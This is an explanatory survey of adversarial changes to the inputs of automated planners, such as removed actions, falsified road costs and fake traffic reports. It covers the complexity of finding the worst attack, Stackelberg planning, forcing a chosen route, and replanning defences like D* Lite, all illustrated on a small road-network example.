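# Defending planning algorithms against adversarial changes to their inputs

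## Planning tasks, plan cost and what an adversary can change

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to choose a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. A planning algorithm, or planner, takes a description of the current situation, a goal, and the available actions with their costs, and returns a plan, preferably one with a low cost. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) traces the field to about 1966 and the desire to give a wheeled robot some autonomy. Planners now route vehicles, schedule production in chemical plants and move virtual machines between servers.

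Most planners assume their input is correct. Someone who closes a road or reports a fake traffic jam can raise the cost of the resulting plan, or make it useless, without touching the planner. Vie, Sheatsley and colleagues (2022) built attacks of this kind in *Adversarial Planning* and were pessimistic about defence. They argued that a planner that looks for the shortest plan is predictable, while one that makes itself unpredictable produces longer plans, which is what the adversary wanted. They suggested that secrecy might be the only way to stop an adversary from interfering. Other defences exist. A planner can replan when something breaks, keep spare routes, minimise its worst-case cost, or prove how much harm a change can do. The right defence depends on what the adversary can change and what the defender wants to preserve, and specifying either requires an exact description of the planner's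 input.

### The planning task

The standard account is STRIPS, named after a planner that the Stanford Research Institute built in 1971 for its robot Shakey. In the version that Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, use, a planning task has a finite set of facts, a set of actions, an initial state and a goal. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Each action *a* has a cost *c(a)* and three sets of facts: its preconditions *pre(a)*, its add effects *add(a)* and its delete effects *del(a)*. The action is applicable in a state *s* if *s* contains all of *pre(a)*, and applying it gives the new state

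*s′* = (*s* \ *del(a)*) ∪ *add(a)*.

The action changes only the facts listed in its effects. The goal is also a set of facts, and any state that contains all of them is a goal state. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a goal state, with each action applicable when its turn comes. The plan's cost is the sum of its actions' costs.

A driver has to get from S to T on a network of six two-way roads. An adversary can slow some of the roads, each by a limited amount.

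| Road | Cost | Most the adversary can add |
|---|---|---|
| S–A | 4 | 1 |
| A–T | 4 | 5 |
| S–B | 5 | 2 |
| B–T | 4 | 2 |
| A–B | 2 | 0 |
| S–T | 12 | 0 |

The cheapest route goes through A and costs 8. The route through B costs 9, S–A–B–T costs 10, S–B–A–T costs 11, and the direct road costs 12.

In STRIPS form, this task has four facts, one for each place the driver can be: S, A, B and T. The action "drive from S to A" has the precondition "at S", adds "at A", deletes "at S" and costs 4. Each road gives two actions, one per direction, so there are twelve actions. Vie and colleagues use the same translation to turn any weighted graph into a planning task. Conversely, every planning task describes a graph whose nodes are states and whose edges are actions, and an optimal plan is a lowest-cost path through that graph from the initial state to a goal state.

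For the driver, the graph of states is just the road map, but state graphs are rarely that small. If the driver must also collect and deliver ten parcels, each of which can be at one of the four places or in the car, the description grows by fifty facts and the actions for loading and unloading, while the number of states grows from 4 to about 39 million. A textbook shortest-path algorithm is fast relative to the number of states, but that number can be exponential in the size of the description the planner receives.

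In complexity theory, a problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it is among the hardest that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input. Researchers believe these problems are harder still.

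Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a STRIPS task has any plan is PSPACE-complete. Helmert and Röger (2023) show in *Computational Complexity of Planning* that deciding whether it has a plan within a given cost limit is also PSPACE-complete. These are worst-case results, and planners are useful because real tasks are often much easier.

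### Searching for a plan

Forward search starts at the initial state, applies every applicable action, and builds the graph outwards until it reaches a goal state. To avoid building most of the graph, planners steer the search with a heuristic *h*, a function that estimates the remaining cost from each state. The A* algorithm also tracks *g*, the cost of the cheapest path found so far to each state. It always expands the state with the smallest *g* + *h*, where expanding a state means generating its successors.

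A heuristic is admissible if it never exceeds the true remaining cost. With an admissible heuristic, A* returns a minimum-cost plan whenever a plan exists. If a lower-cost plan existed, some unexpanded state on it would have a *g* + *h* no larger than that plan's cost, and A* would have expanded that state before returning a plan.

On the road network, every route must end with a road into T, and the lowest cost of any such road is 4. Setting *h* = 4 at S, A and B, and *h* = 0 at T, is therefore admissible. A* expands S first, which gives totals of 4 + 4 = 8 for A, 5 + 4 = 9 for B and 12 + 0 = 12 for T. It expands A next and finds a route to T that costs 8. T now has the smallest total, so A* returns the route through A without expanding B.

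A* with an admissible heuristic is an optimal planner, meaning that it guarantees a lowest-cost plan. A satisficing planner returns some plan, usually a good one, without that guarantee, but it can often handle larger tasks. *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026) gives the usual variants. Weighted A* ranks states by *g* + *wh* with *w* > 1, which gives the estimate more weight. Greedy best-first search ranks them by *h* alone. It does badly on the road network. Expanding S generates T, which has an estimate of 0, so the search takes the direct road and returns a plan of cost 12.

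Optimal and satisficing planners have both improved quickly. Pereira and colleagues had a language model write heuristics together with machine-checked proofs that they are admissible. Their optimal planner solved 281 of 900 competition tasks, while Scorpion, the strongest earlier optimal planner, solved 221. Language models can also plan directly. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) found in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 tasks, while the best conventional planner in the comparison solved 234. A model used this way is a satisficing planner, and somebody has to check its plans with a separate tool.

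*Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) describes three guarantees of an optimal planner: its plans are correct, they have the lowest possible cost, and the tasks it reports as unsolvable really are. These guarantees apply to the task the planner received, so a planner given a falsified task can meet all three and still send the driver on an unnecessarily long route.

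### What the adversary can change

Classical planning assumes that the initial state is completely known and that only the planner's actions change the world. An adversary breaks one of these assumptions. The nominal task is the task before any interference, and a perturbation is a change the adversary makes to it.

The crudest perturbation is to remove actions. Vie and colleagues let their adversary delete up to *k* fully specified actions, such as loading a particular crate into a particular plane at a particular airport. Closing a two-way road therefore takes two deletions, one for each direction, although disrupting a single journey may take only one. Raising an action's cost is milder, but raising it without limit has the same effect as removing the action.

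Removals and higher costs can never help an optimal planner, because every plan that survives was already available at the same cost or less. They sometimes do help a satisficing planner. If an adversary closes the direct road from S to T, greedy best-first search can no longer take it and returns a route of cost 8 or 9 instead of 12. Vie and colleagues saw this effect in one of their test domains, where some attacks lowered the average plan cost.

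Lowering an action's cost, or adding an action that does not exist, can draw a planner towards that action. *Road Traffic Poisoning of Navigation Apps* (Raponi, Sciancalepore and colleagues, 2020) describes attackers who make a congested road look free, so that the app sends victims into the queue. *Exploiting Social Navigation* (2014) considers corrupted map data in the navigation app Waze that could send users along a path that does not exist. Suppose an adversary adds a fictitious road of cost 1 from B to T. The plan that looks best now goes through B and costs 6. A driver who reaches B and finds no such road can still take the real one, for a total cost of 9, but a machine that executes a fixed list of actions is stuck.

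Lures can also make the search return a suboptimal plan, because a heuristic that was admissible before costs fell may now overestimate the remaining cost. If the road from B to T really drops to a cost of 1, a planner that still uses the stored estimate of 4 at B will return the route through A for 8, although the route through B now costs 6. Recomputing the heuristic from the altered task avoids this error. The problem does not arise when costs rise or actions disappear, because the true remaining cost cannot fall and an admissible heuristic stays admissible.

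An adversary can also change the initial state. *PRADA* (2024) covers attacks on route recommendation in which users' requests carry the wrong origin or someone intercepts and alters a request on its way to the server. If the driver is at S but the planner receives B as the starting point, the planner returns the single action "drive from B to T". The plan fails at the first step because the action's precondition, that the driver is at B, is false.

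### Real changes and false reports

An entry in the planner's input that adds 5 to the cost of the road from A to T may describe a real traffic jam or an invented one. In either case, the planner sends the driver through B at a cost of 9. This is the best route if the jam is real, because the route through A would then cost 13, but if the jam is invented, the route through A would cost only 8. Regret is the difference between the cost of the chosen plan and that of the best plan for the true input, so it is 0 if the jam is real and 1 if it is invented. Better sensors can remove the regret caused by a false report, but not the delay caused by a real jam.

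False traffic reports are easy to create. In February 2020 Simon Weckert pulled 99 second-hand smartphones along an empty street in a handcart, and Google Maps changed the street from green to red. Raponi and colleagues point out that emulated phones with faked positions could do the same from anywhere. False reports can also occur without an attacker. In May 2025 a technical error made Google Maps show open German motorways as closed during a busy holiday. According to Engadget's *Google Maps falsely told drivers in Germany that roads across the country*, drivers looking for other routes caused pile-ups nationwide. A false report about one road can therefore increase actual travel times on others. *Traffic networks are vulnerable to disinformation attacks* (2020) studies adversaries who exploit this effect by sending fake alerts to drivers, without tampering with the traffic control system.

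Even without deception, the costs a planner uses and the costs its user pays can differ. Hartmann and Naghizadeh (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning in Network Interdiction Games*, write *c* for the true costs, *ĉ* for the planner's estimates and *d* for the delays that the adversary can impose, with *x* marking the roads under attack. The planner picks the route that minimises *ĉ* + *xd*, and its user then pays *c* + *xd*. The adversary in their model knows both sets of costs and can aim delays at the places where the estimates are wrong. (Their planner is a smuggler and their adversary a government. "Adversary" here means only the party working against the plan.)

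### Timing, knowledge and budget

In an offline attack the adversary makes the change before planning starts, while in an online attack the adversary makes it as the plan is being carried out, when the same change can do more damage. If the driver knows from the start that the road from A to T costs an extra 5, the best route costs 9. If the adversary adds the 5 only after the driver has reached A at a cost of 4, the best way to continue is through B for another 6, which brings the total to 10. *On Greedy and Strategic Evaders in Sequential Interdiction Settings with Incomplete Information* (2018) considers an online adversary who can block roads whenever the traveller arrives at a junction.

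Vie and colleagues distinguish five adversaries by what they know. All five know the goal. The two that attack offline also know the initial state, and the three that attack online know the current state. One offline and one online adversary also know the planner's heuristic, and the strongest, which attacks online, knows the planner's next move as well. Other researchers assume the attacker knows more. In *Optimal Edge Weight Perturbations to Attack Shortest Paths* (Miller, Shafi and colleagues, 2021), the attacker knows the cost of every road. Assuming a fully informed adversary is usually safer for a defender, because a worst-case guarantee against that adversary also holds against a less informed one, except when the defence works by hiding information.

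The budget limits how much the adversary can change, for example by capping the number of actions it can remove. In *Defense Against Shortest Path Attacks* (2023) each road has its own removal cost and the budget caps their sum, while Miller and colleagues cap the total cost added across all roads. Hartmann and Naghizadeh fix the delay on each road and limit the number of roads attacked. The table for the road network gives a separate cap for each road but no limit on how many roads the adversary may slow at once, so it can slow all four vulnerable roads together unless another limit applies. The inputs that a budget allows form an uncertainty set, which contains the inputs the defender agrees to guard against. A guarantee for that set may not hold against an adversary with a larger budget.

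Adversaries also have different goals. Many want to make the plan's cost as high as possible, or to leave the planner with no plan at all. In *Attacking Shortest Paths by Cutting Edges* (Miller, Shafi and colleagues, 2022), the adversary wants traffic to take a particular path, perhaps because it contains a toll road. A small change can be enough. For example, someone who owns a shop at B needs to add only slightly more than 1 to the cost of the road from A to T to make the route through B the lowest-cost one.

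### What the defender may want to keep

The weakest guarantee a defender can ask for is that the goal stays reachable. The driver has three routes with no road in common (through A, through B, and direct), so an adversary who closes any two roads still leaves a route to T, but this guarantee doesn't limit the cost of that route.

A defender with a deadline or limited fuel wants the plan's cost to stay below a bound. The adversary cannot slow the direct road, so its cost is 12 whatever happens to the other roads. The route through A normally has a cost of 8, but the adversary can raise it to 14.

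The third demand is that the plan stays optimal. The route through A costs 1 less than the next-best route, so it remains a lowest-cost route as long as the adversary adds no more than 1 to it in total. Because this demand compares the plan with its alternatives, a plan can meet it without meeting the cost bound, and vice versa. If the adversary adds 2 to the road from A to T, the plan is no longer optimal, but it costs only 1 more than the best route. If every road doubled in cost, the route through A would still be optimal but would cost 16.

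The demands also differ in how hard they are to check after a change. It is easy to check whether a given plan still works and what it now costs by going through its actions, testing their preconditions and adding up their costs. If the plan has failed, finding out whether the goal is still reachable means solving a new planning task. Confirming that the plan is still optimal means ruling out every cheaper plan in the altered task. The last two problems are PSPACE-complete in the worst case.

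## Finding the most damaging change to a planning task

To work out how much damage an adversary could do, a defender has to solve the adversary's problem of finding the most damaging change that the budget allows. On the road network, this is a short calculation. Suppose the adversary closes some roads before the driver leaves S, and the driver then takes the best remaining route.

| Number of closures | A worst choice | Best remaining route | Cost |
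|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | S–A–T | 8 |
| 1 | A–T | S–B–T | 9 |
| 2 | A–T, B–T | S–T | 12 |
| 3 | A–T, B–T, S–T | none | ∞ |

The first closure raises the cost of the driver's best route by 1, the second raises it by another 3, and the third leaves no route. A defender who tested only single closures would badly underestimate the damage possible with a larger budget. The damage also depends on which roads are closed. Closing both roads of the cheapest route, S–A and A–T, still leaves the route through B at a cost of 9, so the second closure adds no further damage.

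### Why testing every combination fails

There are 42 ways to close at most three of the six roads, including closing none, and a computer can try them all in an instant. In a task with 500 actions, there are about 20.7 million ways to remove three and about 2.5 × 10²⁰ ways to remove ten. Testing each combination requires a new run of an optimal planner.

Most of those runs are pointless, because a removal that misses the current optimal plan leaves the cost unchanged. A better method finds an optimal plan, tries removing each of its actions in turn, replans after each removal, and repeats this until the budget runs out. On the road network it takes 15 planning runs instead of 42. If plans have *p* actions, the number of runs grows as *p^k*, which is also the figure that Vie and colleagues give for brute force. With 30-action plans that means about 28,000 runs for three removals and 6 × 10¹⁴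 for ten. (Their own version tries only combinations of actions from the initial plan. On the road network it would miss both of the worst pairs, A–T with B–T and S–A with S–B, because each pair includes a road that is not on the initial route.)

Another possible shortcut, which does not work well for planning tasks in general, is to find a minimum cut, the smallest set of edges whose removal separates the start from the goal. Fast algorithms find minimum cuts, and on the road network the minimum cut is three roads. In a planning task, however, the graph of states is usually too large to write down, and one action can account for a huge number of its edges. When the driver also has ten parcels to deliver, the action "drive from S to A" has one edge for every arrangement of the parcels, or about 9.8 million edges. Removing that action deletes all of them, so the smallest set of edges need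 not correspond to the smallest set of actions.

### The most vital arcs problem

A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the difficulty. The *k* most vital arcs of a graph are the *k* edges whose removal most lengthens the shortest path between two given nodes. Bar-Noy, Khuller and Schieber (1995) proved in *The Complexity of Finding Most Vital Arcs and Nodes* that finding them is NP-hard, even when every edge has length 1.

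Bazgan, Fluschnik and colleagues (2018), in *A More Fine-Grained Complexity Analysis of Finding the Most Vital Edges*, give a proof for undirected graphs that makes the source of the difficulty visible. It starts from the vertex cover problem: choose at most *h* nodes of a graph so that every edge touches at least one of them. This is NP-hard even if the nodes fall into three groups and no edge joins two nodes of the same group. The proof turns such a graph into a road map with a start *s* and a destination *t*:

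- Each node of the original graph becomes one road that is worth closing.
- Each edge of the original graph becomes a short route from *s* to *t*, of length 7 or 8, that uses the two roads standing for its endpoints.
- Every other connection consists of so many parallel paths that the adversary cannot afford to close them all.

The adversary can close *h* roads and wants to raise the distance from 7 to at least 9. To do that, it has to close at least one of the two roads that each short route uses. The closed roads then correspond to a vertex cover, so a fast algorithm for choosing them would also solve vertex cover quickly.

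Vie and colleagues extended the hardness result to planning. Their reduction takes a graph, two nodes *s* and *t*, a number of removals *k* and a target length *h*. It turns the graph into a planning task in the same way as the road network, with a fact for each node and an action for each edge. In a graph of one-way roads, closing an edge has the same effect as removing its action, so removing *k* edges can raise the shortest distance from *s* to *t* to at least *h* if and only if removing *k* actions can raise the optimal plan cost to at least *h*. A fast algorithm for finding the worst removals in a planning task could therefore also be used to find the most vital arcs.

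The planning tasks in this reduction are easy to solve because their state graphs are no bigger than the original road map, so all the difficulty comes from choosing what to remove. In most planning tasks, finding a plan is hard too.

Some special cases are easier when the whole graph fits in memory. Bazgan and colleagues note that an algorithm can find the single most vital edge in almost linear time, and the *k* most vital edges in polynomial time for any fixed *k*, although the exponent grows with *k*. Finding the fewest closures that lengthen the shortest route by at least 1 is also easy if all lengths are whole numbers, but requiring an increase of 2 makes the problem NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a solution within a factor of less than about 4/3 of the adversary's optimum.

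A defender who wants a guarantee needs to know either the worst attack or a proven upper bound on its damage. An attack found by a shortcut may be good enough for an adversary, but it only shows that the damage can be at least that large.

### Attacks that settle for a good answer

Vie and colleagues built such a shortcut, called the window heuristic. Their adversary first generates small random tasks from the same domain, meaning tasks with the same kinds of actions, and finds the most damaging single removal in each by brute force. It stores each removal with a "window", a small piece of the state graph around it. For a maze, the window is a 3 × 3 block of squares with the new wall in the middle. For a STRIPS task, it is a sequence of four states linked by three actions, with object names generalised so that a pattern learned with one plane or airport also fits another. To attack a large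 task, the adversary looks for places that match a stored window and makes the corresponding change. For example, one window from an air cargo domain consists of two flights followed by an unloading, and the adversary removes the unloading.

The maze experiments used D* Lite, a path-finding algorithm that repairs its route when the map changes. The adversary placed one or two walls while the agent was moving. The researchers built the table of windows from 500 random mazes of 15 × 15 squares, each with about a quarter of its squares walled off. An attack counted as a success if it made the path longer or left no path at all.

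| What the adversary knew about the planner | Success with one wall | Success with two walls | Average steps added (one wall / two walls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its heuristic and its next move | 66.86% | 82.65% | 2.48 / 4.62 |
| Its heuristic only | 57.53% | 79.73% | 2.27 / 4.44 |
| Neither | 60.41% | 82.75% | 2.53 / 5.48 |

The paper also gives a second pair of success rates for the adversary that knew neither, 56.52% and 78.98%, and doesn't explain why they differ from those in the table. This adversary did slightly better than the one that knew the heuristic according to the table, but slightly worse according to the second pair. Either way the gap is a few percentage points, so keeping the heuristic secret would have given this planner little protection. The agent could move in only four directions, and its next step was often easy to guess.

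In the other experiments, the adversary attacked Fast Downward, a widely used general-purpose planner, by removing actions from international planning competition tasks before planning started. The adversary knew nothing about how Fast Downward worked, and ran a much simpler planner of its own to predict where Fast Downward would search. The table gives the success rate with up to four removals, and the average change in plan cost for several budgets, leaving out tasks that became unsolvable.

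| Domain | Success rate | 1 removal | 2 removals | 4 removals | 10 removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openstacks | 100% | all unsolvable | all unsolvable | all unsolvable | all unsolvable |
| Airport | 100% | 4.72 | all unsolvable | all unsolvable | all unsolvable |
| Floortile | 95.00% | 2.60 | 3.95 | 5.05 | 3.35 |
| Barman | 85.71% | 0.21 | 3.64 | 8.57 | 14.50 |
| Hiking | 75.00% | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
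| Tetris | 70.59% | 9.18 | 10.47 | 16.47 | 23.29 |
| Data-network | 41.67% | 56.75 | 87.67 | 73.83 | 120.16 |

The airport tasks direct aircraft on the ground in a model of Munich Airport, and two removals were enough to make all of them unsolvable. In some domains, removing three actions out of more than 500 made 70% of the tasks unsolvable. For the data-network domain, in which servers process and exchange data, the paper elsewhere gives a success rate of 58.32%. That rate and the other figure for this domain add up to almost exactly 100%, so one of them is probably the failure rate.

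Vie and colleagues attribute the relatively low success rate in that domain to its independent subgoals. A planner that has to deliver two packages can plan each delivery separately and combine the plans in either order. Removing an action usually disrupts only one delivery, and the planner can keep the rest of its plan. Tasks in the Floortile and Hiking domains don't divide this way, so one removal can force the planner to start again. But a plan has to achieve every subgoal, so even when subgoals are independent, an adversary can still make the whole task unsolvable by making one package undeliverable.

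### What a change in plan cost measures

With six removals, the average plan cost in the data-network domain fell by 7. Fast Downward was running as a satisficing planner, and its heuristic gave many states the same estimate, so the planner chose among them more or less at random. A removal could push the search into a neglected region that contained a lower-cost plan.

The difference between two satisficing plan costs therefore mixes the effect of the attack with changes in how well the planner searched, so it does not measure harm. It can understate or overstate the harm. Closing the direct road from S to T lowers the cost of the route that greedy best-first search returns, although the optimal cost stays at 8. If the adversary closes A–T instead, greedy search still returns the direct road at a cost of 12. Comparing that with the original optimum of 8 suggests a loss of 4, but the true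 loss is 1.

The exact measure of an attack's harm is the optimal cost after the attack minus the optimal cost before it. When neither optimal cost is available, the defender can bound the increase. Let *U* be the cost of any plan for the nominal task and *L* a proven lower bound on the cost of that task's plans, and let *U′* and *L′* be the same quantities after the attack. The true increase lies between *L′* − *U* and *U′* − *L*. For removals, it also cannot be negative.

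Averages over the tasks that remain solvable also need care, because a task drops out of the average once an attack makes it unsolvable. In Floortile, the average cost increase fell from 5.05 with four removals to 3.35 with ten, but this does not mean the larger attack was milder. A defender therefore needs to see the share of tasks that became unsolvable alongside the average cost increase for the rest.

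### Stackelberg planning

Speicher, Steinmetz and colleagues (2018), in *Stackelberg Planning*, turned the search for the worst change into an exact planning problem. The name comes from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analysed markets in which one firm moves first and another responds. A Stackelberg planning task has one initial state and two separate sets of actions. The leader, here the adversary, acts first. The follower, here the defender's planner, then finds a lowest-cost plan from the resulting state to the goal. The leader tries to maximise the cost of that plan while minimising the cost of its own actions.

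On the road network, each road gets a fact stating that it is open, and driving along the road requires that fact. The leader has six actions, each of which closes one road at a cost of 1. Each choice of leader actions gives a pair (*L*, *F*), where *L* is the leader's total cost and *F* is the cost of the follower's best plan. One pair dominates another if its *L* is no higher, its *F* is no lower, and the two pairs differ. The undominated pairs form the Pareto frontier. Here they are (0, 8), (1, 9), (2, 12) and (3, ∞), the same values as in the first table of this section. Closing S–A and A–T gives (2, 9), which is dominated by (1, 9).

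Leader actions can have preconditions, so the model can describe an adversary that has to work to reach its target. In *Faster Stackelberg Planning via Symbolic Search and Information Sharing*, Torralba, Speicher and colleagues (2021) give the example of a saboteur who has to walk to a road before blocking it. If the saboteur does nothing, the driver's route costs 5. Blocking a nearby road costs the saboteur 1 and raises the driver's cost to 16, and a total cost of 3 is enough to make the driver's goal unreachable. Walking to a different road and blocking that one also costs the saboteur 3, but leaves the driver's cost at 5.

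The original algorithm, leader-follower search, starts from the state in which the leader has done nothing. At each state the leader can reach, it calls an optimal planner to find the follower's best response. It adds the resulting pair to the frontier unless another pair dominates it, and deletes any pairs that the new one dominates. Then it applies every available leader action and continues from the resulting states. The final frontier is exact because the search covers every leader state and each follower plan is optimal.

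Several shortcuts save work without giving up this guarantee. If closing a road does not affect the follower's last plan, that plan's cost is an upper bound on the new cost, and the search can often skip the planner call. If the frontier already contains an outcome that the leader cannot improve on, the search abandons branches with a higher leader cost. For example, once three closures have cut off T, it does not try four. The search can also consider only leader actions that might break the follower's current plan, plus the actions that enable or interfere with them. This generalises the trick of removing only actions on the current optimal plan.

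Speicher and colleagues tested the method on 3,263 tasks with up to 4,096 leader actions, with a limit of 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory per task. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, a few added walls usually made the goal unreachable, and the search solved at least 80% of the tasks. In Logistics and Visitall it solved very few, even with a handful of leader actions, because computing the follower's optimal plans took too long. Replacing the optimal planner with a satisficing one raised the share solved in both domains to about 90% for the smallest sets of leader actions. The resulting frontier was no longer exact and could overstate the damage but not understate it. On average the area under the frontier grew by about 10%, and in Visitall it doubled.

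Torralba and colleagues sped up the leader's side by handling large sets of states together and reusing plans and cost bounds from one follower task in others. On a new set of 1,059 tasks, their best version solved 826, while the best version of the older search solved 681. On the original benchmarks, the older search solved slightly more tasks, 681 to 652.

In many tasks, the leader can make the goal unreachable at a low cost. The frontier then jumps to infinity and doesn't show how much the follower could still achieve. To address this, Torralba and colleagues let the follower abandon individual subgoals for a penalty of 10,000 each. In one delivery example, the ordinary frontier had only two points, a follower cost of 21 with no interference and an infinite follower cost at a leader cost of 1. With penalties, a leader cost of 1 gave a follower cost of 10,017, which is the penalty for one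 abandoned subgoal plus a plan of cost 17 for the rest. Making the follower abandon a second subgoal required a leader cost of 4.

Behnke and Steinmetz (2024) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Stackelberg Planning and Meta-Operator Verification* that Stackelberg planning is, in general, PSPACE-complete, like ordinary planning. An algorithm can guess the leader's actions one at a time, storing only the current state, and then check that the follower has no plan below a given cost. Both steps need only a polynomial amount of memory.

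If plans must be short, meaning that their length is at most polynomial in the size of the task, ordinary planning becomes NP-complete. A proposed plan can be checked quickly by executing it. A proposed attack is harder to check, because the checker must rule out every short follower plan. Behnke and Steinmetz showed that deciding whether some leader plan makes every short follower plan fail is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the class one level above NP. A defender can still translate this problem into an ordinary planning task and give it to an ordinary planner, but unless NP and Σ₂ᵖ are equal, some of the translated tasks will need exponentially longer plans.

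### Forcing a chosen route

An adversary may instead want the driver to use a particular route. *PATHATTACK* (2021) introduced this problem as Force Path Cut, in which the adversary removes edges with the smallest total removal cost so that a chosen path becomes the shortest one. Suppose the chosen route is S–A–B–T, with length 10. Two routes are shorter, S–A–T at 8 and S–B–T at 9. Closing A–T and S–B blocks both and leaves the chosen route open.

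The problem is NP-complete, and Miller and colleagues later proved that even coming arbitrarily close to the optimum is hard. They started from the problem of disconnecting three nodes of a graph by removing as few edges as possible. They then added a long target path between two of the nodes, and so many alternative paths through the third that cutting them all would require removing too many edges. The path lengths are chosen so that any connection left between two of the three nodes in the original graph creates a route at least as short as the target. Making the target the shortest path therefore requires disconnecting the three nodes.

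The same researchers also showed how to approximate the optimal solution. Every competing path must lose at least one edge, and removing one edge can break several paths. Repeatedly removing the edge that breaks the most remaining paths per unit of removal cost gives a solution within a logarithmic factor of the optimum. Real instances are often much easier than this bound suggests. A variant of *PATHATTACK* based on linear programming found the optimal solution in over 98% of more than 20,000 experiments.

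The problem also becomes easier in theory if the adversary adds cost to edges instead of removing them. Miller and colleagues proved that an algorithm can then find the attack that adds the least total cost, to any fixed precision, in polynomial time. The cost added to an edge can take any non-negative value, and an optimal attack adds none to the chosen path. After the attack, every competing path must cost at least as much as the chosen path, plus a margin δ if the adversary wants the chosen path to be strictly cheapest. These conditions are linear, so minimising the total added cost is a linear program. With removals, each edge is either present or absent, and the problem loses the structure that makes linear programs easy to solve.

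There can be far too many conditions to write down. In a network of 20 nodes with a road between every two of them, more than 6 × 10¹⁵ paths visit every node on the way from a given start to a given destination. The PATHPERTURB algorithm gets around this by constraint generation, adding conditions only when it needs them. With δ = 0, forcing S–A–B–T goes as follows:

1. With no added cost, the cheapest route is S–A–T at 8. The algorithm adds the condition that this route must cost at least 10, and the linear program puts 2 on A–T.
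2. The cheapest route is now S–B–T at 9. The algorithm adds the same condition for this route, and the linear program puts 1 on S–B as well.
3. No competing route now costs less than 10, so the algorithm stops with a total added cost of 3.

Any slight extra cost on both roads breaks the remaining ties. The algorithm never had to consider S–B–A–T or the direct road.

Miller and colleagues tested PATHPERTURB on artificial networks with about 160,000 edges and on real networks, including the roads of Pennsylvania and the northeastern United States. They compared it with a greedy method that repeatedly increases the weight of one edge on the current shortest path. PATHPERTURB usually reduced the required budget by 25% to somewhat more than 50%, but typically took about ten times as long. A defender who relies on the greedy method can therefore conclude that manipulating a network requires up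 to about twice the budget it actually does.

### Falsified traffic data

The calculation for added cost also works when the delays are false. Reporting slightly more than two units of delay on A–T and slightly more than one on S–B would send the driver along S–A–B–T at a true cost of 10, for a regret of 2. Simon Weckert's handcart of phones and the false motorway closures on Google Maps both diverted drivers in this way.

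Once many drivers respond, the costs are no longer fixed. Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2026), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing*, use a standard formula for the travel time on a road with *n* vehicles:

*W*(*n*) = *f* · (1 + *b*(*n*/*c*)^*p*).

Here *f* is the travel time on an empty road, *c* is the road's capacity, and *b* and *p* describe how quickly congestion builds up. With the common values *b* = 0.15 and *p* = 4, a road that takes 4 minutes when empty takes 4.6 minutes at capacity and 13.6 minutes at twice capacity.

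The adversary in this model can change the reported travel time of every road at every time step, knows where all the vehicles are, and wants to maximise total travel time. It has no fixed budget, but Eghtesad and colleagues argue that the risk of detection limits it, because a correct alarm stops all further false data. They train an adversary and a detector against each other by reinforcement learning, repeatedly adding a new strategy for each side that does well against the other side's current mix of strategies. At an exact equilibrium of this game, no attack could raise total travel time above a known value. However, the training finds only approximate best responses, so a stronger attack than any it found may exist.

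Other recent work fixes the attack in advance. *Day-to-Day Traffic Network Modeling under Route-Guidance Misinformation* (2026) considers an adversary that understates the cost of routes. Using only public maps, the adversary picks the roads most central to the network and multiplies the displayed cost of any route that uses one of them by 1 − γ, where γ is the intensity of the attack. If B–T were the target on the road network, an intensity just above 1/9 would bring the displayed cost of the route through B below 8 and draw the driver onto it. The paper treats the attack as an upper bound because the model includes no platform defences and the attacker doesn't need to avoid detection. But the most central roads may not be the most damaging ones to target, so the result is not necessarily a worst case over all attacks of the same size.

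Attackers can also falsify the map that a self-driving car builds from its own cameras. In *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), printed patches designed to make a bend look straight reduced the average precision of detected road boundaries from 48.9% to 39.0%. Blinding a camera reduced the average precision of detected lane dividers from 54.2% to 44.4%. The researchers also measured how often the planner could no longer reach its goal, and found that a drop of only 1 to 3 percentage points in map precision could cause serious planning errors.

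## Replanning during execution

The simplest defence is to change the plan when it stops working. The planner computes a plan, and the driver or robot carries out the first action. A monitor then compares the resulting state with the one the plan predicted. Execution continues unless the two differ, in which case the planner makes a new plan from the current state, using everything learned so far. Recourse is the freedom to change the plan in this way after seeing part of the perturbation.

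How early the monitor detects a problem depends on what it checks. If it tests only the preconditions of the next action, the driver learns of a closed road on reaching it. If it receives traffic reports, it can check the rest of the plan after each report and detect a distant closure sooner. Neither check reveals that a road outside the plan has become faster, because the old plan still works.

Koenig and Likhachev study a common version of this loop for robots in *Fast Replanning for Navigation in Unknown Terrain*. The robot assumes that all unexplored terrain is passable, follows the shortest path under that assumption, and replans when it meets an obstacle. The loop has to end, because the robot either reaches its goal along the current path or learns of a new obstacle, and it can learn of each obstacle only once.

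Suppose the driver on the road network follows the same strategy. The adversary has closed A–T and B–T, and the driver learns that a road is closed only when they reach one end of it.

| Driver is at | Discovers | Cheapest remaining route | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | nothing | S–A–T, cost 8 | 0 |
| A | A–T is closed | A–B–T, cost 6 | 4 |
| B | B–T is closed | B–S–T, cost 17 | 6 |
| T | – | – | 23 |

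With hindsight the driver would have taken the direct road for 12, so the regret is 11.

### D* Lite

Rerunning A* after every discovery can take minutes on large maps, during which the robot stands idle, and most of the work repeats the previous search. Koenig and Likhachev's "D* Lite" (2002) introduced a faster algorithm of the same name, which keeps the results of the last search and recomputes only those that the change affects and the robot needs. It moves the robot in the same way as D*, an older and more complicated algorithm. *Fast Replanning*, a project page from Koenig's research group, IDM Lab, lists a Mars rover and the winning car in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles, among the systems that used variants of these ideas.

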